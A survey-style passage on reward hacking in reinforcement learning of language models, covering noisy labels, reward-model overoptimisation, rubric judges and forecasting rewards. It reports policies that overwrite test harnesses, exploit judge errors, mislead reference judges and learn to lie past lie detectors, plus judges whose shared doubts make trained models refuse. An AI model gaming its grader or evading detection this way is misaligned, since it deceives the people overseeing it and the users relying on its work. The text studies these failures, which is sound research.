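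Models find an exploit more easily if they have seen it before. In 2026 experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues gave models a test harness that they could overwrite. Two of eight models learned to overwrite it through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the hack, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

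### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

An answer checker can work perfectly and still give wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a model on labels that were supposedly all incorrect and found it nearly as good on MATH-500 as one trained on correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those labels and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and some labels gave the right answer in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list valid answers, checked the labels against those lists and discarded 16.4% of the set.

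The remaining 12,769 wrong labels came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang trained the same model on these labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The average drop across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

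The model already tended to make these mistakes, so it easily matched the wrong labels. Its average training reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going unusually well. But when both models were given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer than the starting model.

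Zhu and Kang also tested Cai and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards. It did not consistently help, even when they gave it the true share of wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang also ran the experiment in reverse, by removing natural errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1% lower after training on the original labels than on the corrected ones. Only two of the five were Qwen models, and human annotators had made the errors during ordinary work, so this is some of the best evidence that the effect extends beyond artificial noise. But the training set was small, and an error rate of 62% is high even for a flawed dataset.

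### Reconciling "good enough" with "destructive"

The two papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to invert a group each time a problem came up, so correct programs still earned more on average as long as fewer than half of the groups were inverted. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, and each favoured a mistake the model already tended to make. On those questions *J* is negative, and more training does not average the error out.

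The titles also refer to different amounts of error. Zhu and Kang found the largest losses with training sets in which every label is wrong, while Plesner and colleagues call their checker good enough at error rates of up to about 30%. With 10% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points, which is close to the losses under random inversion.

At a 50% error rate, randomly inverting verdicts did more harm than using wrong labels. Inversion erased most or all of the benefit of training in Plesner's and Lv's experiments, whereas in Zhu and Kang's experiments, policies trained with 50% wrong labels ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training. A grader using a wrong label still rejects every wrong answer except the one that matches the label, while inverting the verdict rewards all wrong answers. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only rough.

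Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error a grader makes affects training more than how often it errs. The worst outcomes, plateaus and collapse, come from false acceptances that the policy can trigger. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or do little harm. In one harmless case they cite, weak unit tests for Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The policy did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests over 800 steps.

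The evidence supports this conclusion for the overall error rate. Egashira and colleagues' one-sided tolerance lowered that rate but made training worse. However, how often an error occurs when the policy does what triggers it matters a great deal. The same "python" error was almost harmless at 50% but destroyed the policy at 100%.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* also reported a result that seems to contradict the theory. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards unrelated to its answers, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *J* is 0 for unrelated rewards, so the policy should only have drifted. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder mathematics competition.

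Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it above 1, but the lower limit still prevents large falls. Both limits can restrict a rare token. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping then favours whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a code-like style that tends to produce correct answers, so strengthening that style would improve its score.

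*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model had been trained on the benchmark's problems. Its main evidence, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, is that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

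A third explanation is the strength of the model. Chen and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they find gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a similar view by comparing tasks. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both improved on some tasks they were already good at. Neither improved on difficult logic puzzles, and Llama did not improve on mathematics. The paper concludes that a model's existing ability at the task, and not contamination alone, determines how well it tolerates bad rewards.

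The explanations can all be partly true. Contamination explains well the size of the gain on MATH-500 and why it nearly disappeared on a newer test, but it doesn't easily explain why Llama improved on other tasks. Existing ability fits that pattern better, though it describes when the gains appear and not what causes them. Clipping would explain how the gains arise, but the size of its effect is disputed. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

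Some of the improvement in these experiments may not be new ability. Before any training, Egashira and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on their sums from 20.6% to 53.3% by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely words more often. Given 16 attempts per question at that temperature, the untrained model solved 93.8% of the questions, slightly more than the 91.0% it solved after clean training. Anything that makes such a model more consistent will raise its score on a single attempt, even a reward that contains no information about correctness. Plesner and colleagues had a related problem, because their noise did not affect the penalty for failing to produce a code block. Even with half of the groups inverted, their policy's best score was about 11 points above its starting score.

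### Tasks and models outside the experiments

Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. If Qwen models improve even with random rewards, they are poorly suited to measuring the damage a bad reward does. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single seed, probably in part because repeating a run takes a lot of computation. Each run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

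Runs of a few hundred steps may also be too short to reveal an error that a policy seldom triggers. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments with another training algorithm, accuracy held steady until about step 200 and then began to fall.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also choose the error. The experiments can show what happens if a grader accepts any answer containing "python", but not how likely a real grader is to have such a weakness or how long a policy would take to find it. Later experiments with real model judges address those questions.

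For safety, the larger gap is that none of these experiments uses disputed labels. An error in these experiments is a departure from the correct verdict, so the task must have one. When careful raters split 60 to 40 over whether a reply is harmful, researchers have no error-free checker to add errors to or to score the trained policy with. They could instead train a policy on one group of raters' labels and score it with another group's, using a dataset such as DICES that keeps every vote.

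## Training experiments against model judges and rubrics

Tasks that need a model judge usually have no exact checker to supply the true score, so researchers use a second, usually stronger, grader as the reference. The policy trains on the training judge's scores, and researchers periodically score its outputs with the reference grader, which they keep out of training. If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, but if only the training score rises, it is probably learning to satisfy its judge.

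### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those pairs. They optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

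One of their two methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far this moves the outputs from the starting model by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes its outputs than the starting model did. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

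Writing *d* for the square root of KL, they found that the true reward follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where the constants *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. The starting model has a reward of 0. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where it equals *a*²/4*b*. Further selection lowers it, and at twice the peak distance, *d* = *a*/*b*, the whole gain has gone.

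Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. The peak is then at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses. With 60,000 responses, about a third of the peak gain is lost, even though the small model's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit at the larger values was a prediction.

Their other method was reinforcement learning, where the formula is *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different constants. The true reward again rises and then falls, but the policy moves much further from the starting model for the same gain.

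Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the small reward model was trained on. A model trained only on cases where longer answers are better, for example, may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the small model's scores would not explain the fall. If its score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing higher scores would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the score rises. With equal variances, the expected true reward would rise by half as much as the score.

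Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL distance, and it acted much like early stopping. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the truth. The effect of the amount of preference data is less well understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but did not produce an explicit law. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can actively manipulate the grader.

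### Splitting one judgement into many

Recent experiments mostly use a model judge with a rubric. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the judge awards. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance *τ*², the variance of the reward is

*τ*²/*M*, with *M* = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

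Ten equally weighted criteria give an *M* of 10, so the noise variance falls to a tenth. If one of the ten has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, *M* is only 3.6.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with rubrics that another model had written from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The trained model improved on four reasoning benchmarks, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so this gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Averaging scores across a rubric's ten criteria cancels out errors only if they are independent. If a judge gives credit for anything that sounds relevant, it will do so on all ten criteria, and averaging won't remove the error.

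### A judge that misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference grader was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between its scores and the training scores came from the judges.

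On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. False acceptances made up 10.3% of all its verdicts and false rejections 6.8%. If the panel counted between 20% and 70% of the criteria as met, the judge's *J* was above 0.5. The theory predicts that random errors of that size slow learning. In the experiment, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the judge's errors.

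To see what the policy was learning, the researchers checked it every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous check. They counted a new acceptance as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
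| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak medical judge, so the rise wasn't limited to the smallest policy. However, each of the four main runs used only one random seed.

The rise may exaggerate the growth in hacking. Once a policy has made the improvements it can, few new credits are real, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of them. But random errors alone would not make the policy worse, and the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

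In most wrong credits, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, credited a point the response had not stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Each of these errors accounted for roughly a third. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three errors occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges.

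The panel agrees only moderately well with experts. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the credits that the panel counted as its errors may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, yet the difference in training was large.

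Running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that requires no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training score was highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop earlier.

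### A rubric that omits what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

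The judges were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal came from the rubric's criteria. In the rubrics that the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every false statement that a policy might add. The researchers did not retrain the policy with a rebalanced rubric, so it is plausible but untested that this imbalance caused the reversal.

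The comparison without a rubric isn't neutral either, because its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score conciseness separately. Some patients might prefer the longer answer, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to defend as a matter of taste. HealthBench can't settle the question because it also grades with rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards answers for including things.

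The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality, judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A developer who sees such a decline needs to know its source, because a better judge can correct misapplied criteria, but missing criteria have to be added to the rubric.

### How long a policy takes to find a bias

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added one bias at a time to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The score without the bonus served as the reference. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction following and medical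 questions.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which a gap between the two scores had appeared together with frequent use of the feature in high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

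| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | Blessing phrases | – | Not during the run |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
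| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical questions | Output format | – | Not during the run |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature had a higher odds ratio. As with the trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments, training probably reinforced these features along with the good answers they appeared in. But there were only six runs, and self-praise came last in both tasks, so something else about it could explain part of the pattern. The policy never exploited two of the biases, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the features involved were too rare in its normal responses. The policy might have found these biases in a longer run.

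The hacking also reduced performance on separate tests. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a model judge, some of the hacked policies scored as high as the clean one or higher. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge may also give higher scores for the features those policies learned to produce.

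They also built a detection agent that has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and training scores, but not the planted bias. It compares outputs from early and late in training, and it found the hacking in all six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of them.

### Lie detectors as rewards

Safety graders can fail in the same way when developers train on them. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied training that uses a lie detector to help decide which responses to reward. Such training could teach the policy to lie in ways the detector misses.

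Reinforcement learning produced honest policies when the detector's hit rate, the share of lies it catches, was high enough, but at lower hit rates it could produce policies that evaded the detector and kept lying. Training on a fixed set of responses was less prone to this, plausibly because the policy had fewer chances to try new kinds of lie.

The detector's hit rate can determine whether training rewards honesty or lying. Suppose an honest reply scores 1, an undetected lie scores 2 because it pleases the user more, and a detected lie scores 0. Lying then scores higher on average than honesty if the detector catches fewer than half of the lies. With a detector that catches 80% of lies at the start, training rewards honesty more than lying, but if the policy finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 30% of the time, training rewards that kind of lie more than honesty.

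### A policy that also fooled the reference grader

The reference grader can also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference grader, which scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. The researchers used those scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps.

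Training against judges that did not reason produced the pattern Gao and colleagues had described, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: the training score climbed towards 9 while the reference score eventually fell. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. With judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, both scores rose, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

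When the researchers read the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked, although the experiment was designed so that the second result would indicate real improvement. The policy still misled the reference judge after they rewrote that judge's instructions to prevent this. It also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy there.

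Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses did not predict which training judges would produce this result. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Final score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.85 | Low |
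| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | High, but the Llama policy had fooled it |

The two 4B judges agreed with the reference almost equally well. The one that had copied the reference's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool that judge could fool the reference as well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which took no part in training.

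### Errors that graders share

If a reference grader shares some of the training judge's errors, it will underestimate reward hacking. For example, if careful people would reject 50 of 100 new credits, but the reference grader makes the same mistake as the training judge on 30 of those, the measured error rate would be 20% instead of 50%. A large gap between the two graders is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting its judge, but a small gap is weak evidence that it isn't.

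Mahmoud and colleagues chose models from different companies, which reduces this problem by an unknown amount. Each model on their panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, a much higher figure than the macro-F1 scores of about 80 against experts. The two figures come from different measures and different responses, but here too, close agreement among models does little to show that they are right. The researchers do not rule out that the panel shares errors with the training judges.

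*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of rubric training with several judges, acknowledges that adding more judges to the reward doesn't remove the errors they share. It also warns about discarding responses on which the judges disagree, since one judge may have noticed a safety problem that the others missed. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges share a doubt, the trained model refuses, and that using a jury doesn't prevent this.

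Gupta and Joshi list protecting the reference grader from hacking as an open problem. Some checks, such as the benchmarks with answer keys that Bhattarai and colleagues used, do not rely on another model's opinion, but many open-ended tasks have no answer key. The training judge, the reference judge and an outside benchmark all gave the Llama policy high scores, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the policy's outputs.

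## Studies that compare early grades with later outcomes

Researchers who trained policies against model judges could run the reference grader at any time. The truth about a forecast or a research idea may take months to arrive, so a developer who wants to train sooner has to reward a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of the later one. Medical statisticians have learned from some serious mistakes when to distrust surrogate outcomes.

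### Prentice's condition

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared such drugs with a placebo. Patients taking two of them, encainide and flecainide, died at more than twice the rate of patients on the placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs raised the risk of death in another way, which a count of irregular beats did not show.

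In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that an early measure is a valid surrogate for a later outcome only if it accounts for the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Patients with the same early measurement must then have the same chance of the outcome whether or not they took the drug. The surrogate in the heart trial did not meet this condition, because patients with equally few irregular beats had different chances of survival depending on whether they had taken the drug.

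For an automated grader, the treatment is a round of training, the early measure is the grader's score, and the later outcome is whether the output meets the target. Prentice's condition requires outputs with the same score to be equally likely to meet the target before and after training. The condition fails badly for the arithmetic policy that learned to write "python", because by the end of training a rewarded answer was almost certainly wrong.

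### Judge scores as surrogates

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether a model judge's score remains a valid surrogate when the policy changes. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and replies from five policies. A cheap judge scored every reply, and GPT-5, which they call the oracle, supplied the labels they treated as true. They fitted a curve on one policy's replies to convert the cheap judge's scores into expected oracle scores. They then used a small sample of oracle scores from each of the other policies to check whether the curve's average error was zero.

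The curve passed this check for three policies but failed for a fourth, which the researchers had designed to be unhelpful. The oracle, GPT-5, rated the fourth policy's replies 0.31 lower on average than the curve predicted. Confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores did even worse, missing the true value in all 50 repetitions. Because GPT-5 graded the same replies on the same day as the cheap judge, the experiment shows how well a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, but not whether either predicts what users do later.

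In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can rely on automated grades to release a change to an AI product without first running an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version. The company needs to know whether, across many past changes, a rise in the grade went with a rise in the outcome, here users' later behaviour. Schultzberg calls this relationship trial-level surrogacy. A judge's agreement with people, whether on individual replies or on which models are best, can't establish it. He also proves that trial-level surrogacy is independent of Prentice's condition.

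For example, suppose two changes to a chatbot each raise a satisfaction score, and in both trials the score accounts for the whole effect on how long users stay. If a higher score goes with longer stays in one trial and shorter stays in the other, Prentice's condition holds in both, but we can't tell from a rise in the score which way the outcome will move. The condition could also fail in every trial even though the score predicts the effect perfectly. This would happen if every change raised the score and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms.

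Schultzberg also shows that a judge can reverse the sign of an effect if its accuracy differs between the old and new versions. Suppose 60% of replies are good before a change and 50% after it. A judge that misgrades 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones accepts 58% of replies before the change and 50% after, so it correctly shows a decline. If the new version's style leads the judge to accept 40% of bad replies instead of 10%, it accepts 65% after the change and wrongly shows an improvement. Grading more replies would make this result more precise but would not correct the error.

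Noise can also make a good surrogate look weak. In Schultzberg's worked example, true effects on the grade explain 60% of the variation in true effects on the outcome. Real differences between changes account for 80% of the variation in the measured grades and 50% of the variation in the measured outcomes, and sampling noise accounts for the rest. The measured grades therefore explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variation in the measured outcomes. A company that saw this figure might wrongly abandon a useful grader.

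Schultzberg studied real data on 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. He found a weak relationship between grades and outcomes, and noise was not the problem because both measurements were precise. Under his rule for deciding which changes are safe to release without a test, all 183 needed an A/B test.

His method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in the paper. This assumption is even harder to meet in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever raises the grade, while developers usually made the past changes for other reasons.

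### Training on questions that have already resolved

Researchers can train a forecasting policy without waiting for new outcomes, because an event's outcome doesn't depend on what the policy predicted. They can grade a forecast written today against the outcome of a question that resolved last year, provided that the policy doesn't know the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on questions that had already resolved. For each question, they picked a cutoff date, gave the policy only news articles published by then and asked for the probability of a later event. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decided whether the event had happened. All the events resolved after the end of the policy's original training data, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

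The reward was the log score, which is log *p* if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't, where *p* is the stated probability. Training used 5,120 questions with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025, and the policy made four forecasts for each. The researchers tested the policy on 500 later questions generated in the same way and on 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting site. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

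| Forecaster | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.198 |

The trained model beat a model with seven times as many parameters on both sets of questions. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies also fell by half on the Metaculus questions and by about two-thirds on the generated ones.

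The untrained model forecast poorly, though. Its log scores were −0.721 and −0.717, worse than the −0.693 it would have got by answering 50% to every question, which also gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the gain must come from learning to be less overconfident. It is harder to say how much comes from better use of the news. If only 30% of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who always said 30% would have a Brier score of 0.21, close to the trained model's 0.198 on generated questions. The comparison doesn't include such a forecaster.

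Turtel and colleagues argue that mistakes by the model that resolves the questions only add noise, because it is never given the forecasts. This does prevent a policy from influencing its answers with persuasive arguments. But if the resolving model tends to answer "no" whenever an event got little press coverage, the policy can learn to give low probabilities to obscure events. The generated test questions would share that error, so the Metaculus results are better evidence. Another reason to prefer them is that the researchers work at the company whose platform they used to generate the questions.

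The backlog also covers a limited period. Questions must resolve after the policy's training data ends and before the developer starts training, and the ones in this experiment took from days to several weeks to resolve. For one-year forecasts, a developer would need a policy whose knowledge is more than a year out of date. The method also doesn't work for new research ideas, because they have no past outcomes to look up.

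### How noisy a true outcome can be

Luck can give the better forecast the worse Brier score, as in the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance. Expected scores show how many questions it takes for this luck to average out. For such an event, the expected score of a forecaster who says 0.7 is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and for one who says 0.9 it is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

The first forecaster is better by 0.04 on average. On a single question, however, the overconfident forecaster does better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so for its average to reach two standard errors,

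*n* = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

Telling the two apart therefore takes about 84 resolved questions, assuming the events are independent. Against a forecaster who says 0.8, it would take about 336, because halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

The usual training recipe can turn this noise into a bias. Suppose such an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of a policy's forecasts for it are 0.7 and half are 0.9. With the log score as the reward, subtracting the group mean gives the 0.9 forecasts an advantage of 0.13 if the event happens and −0.55 if it doesn't. The average is −0.08, so training correctly discourages them overall. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would change these advantages to 1 and −1, for an average of 0.4, and training would then favour the overconfident forecasts even though every outcome was recorded correctly. Turtel and colleagues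 subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the outcome

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, regard outcomes as too slow and noisy to train on. They looked for faults such as overstated evidence in 150 attempts at 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Attempts with faults predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes don't reveal bad reasoning. But thirty questions are too few to detect a moderate difference, and the result could also mean that these faults do little harm to forecasts.

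Their reward comes from a model judge, GLM-5.2, which is never given the outcome. It applies a rubric with three criteria in each of five areas: information search, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the record of earlier findings. The average score becomes a reward between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as an invented fact makes the reward −1. They also changed the harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. In the new harness, the model being trained periodically condenses its findings into a short summary and discards the rest, and the judge grades each stretch of work separately.

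Chai and colleagues prove that such a rubric reduces the noise in training without changing its average direction, provided that its score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the expected outcome reward at that point. They therefore assume that the rubric is a good surrogate for the outcome, which can be tested only on resolved questions.

The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and on 126 from Polymarket. The paper reports two of the Polymarket results only as differences from the market's own score of 0.134, so those two scores were calculated from the differences.

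| Qwen3.6-35B version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Plain harness, rubric reward with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Plain harness, rubric reward with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| New harness, trained on examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| New harness, then rubric reward with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| New harness, then rubric reward with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

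GRPO is the group-comparison recipe, and PPO is an older one that compares each reward with a learned prediction of it. The rubric reward improved both the ForecastBench and Polymarket scores in three of the four runs. In the fourth, PPO with the plain harness, the ForecastBench score barely changed and the Polymarket score got worse. The best model beat GPT-5.5 on both sets, but no model beat the market.

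Some of these differences are too small to interpret. By the calculation above, detecting a gap of 0.04 takes about 80 questions, so PPO's gain on ForecastBench in the new harness is probably real. Its gain on Polymarket was 0.015, which would take more than 200 questions to detect, and there were only 126, all from a single week. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real questions vary in difficulty and can depend on the same events.

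None of these models trained on outcomes, so the experiment shows that a rubric can help, but not that it is better than waiting for outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' results can't settle that comparison because they used an older model and gave it the articles, whereas Chai and colleagues' policy searched the web.

### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares scores given to research ideas before and after they were carried out. It covers 43 proposals for research on prompting language models, 19 by human experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers first scored the written proposals. The team then randomly assigned each proposal to a researcher, who spent 103 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.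 The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

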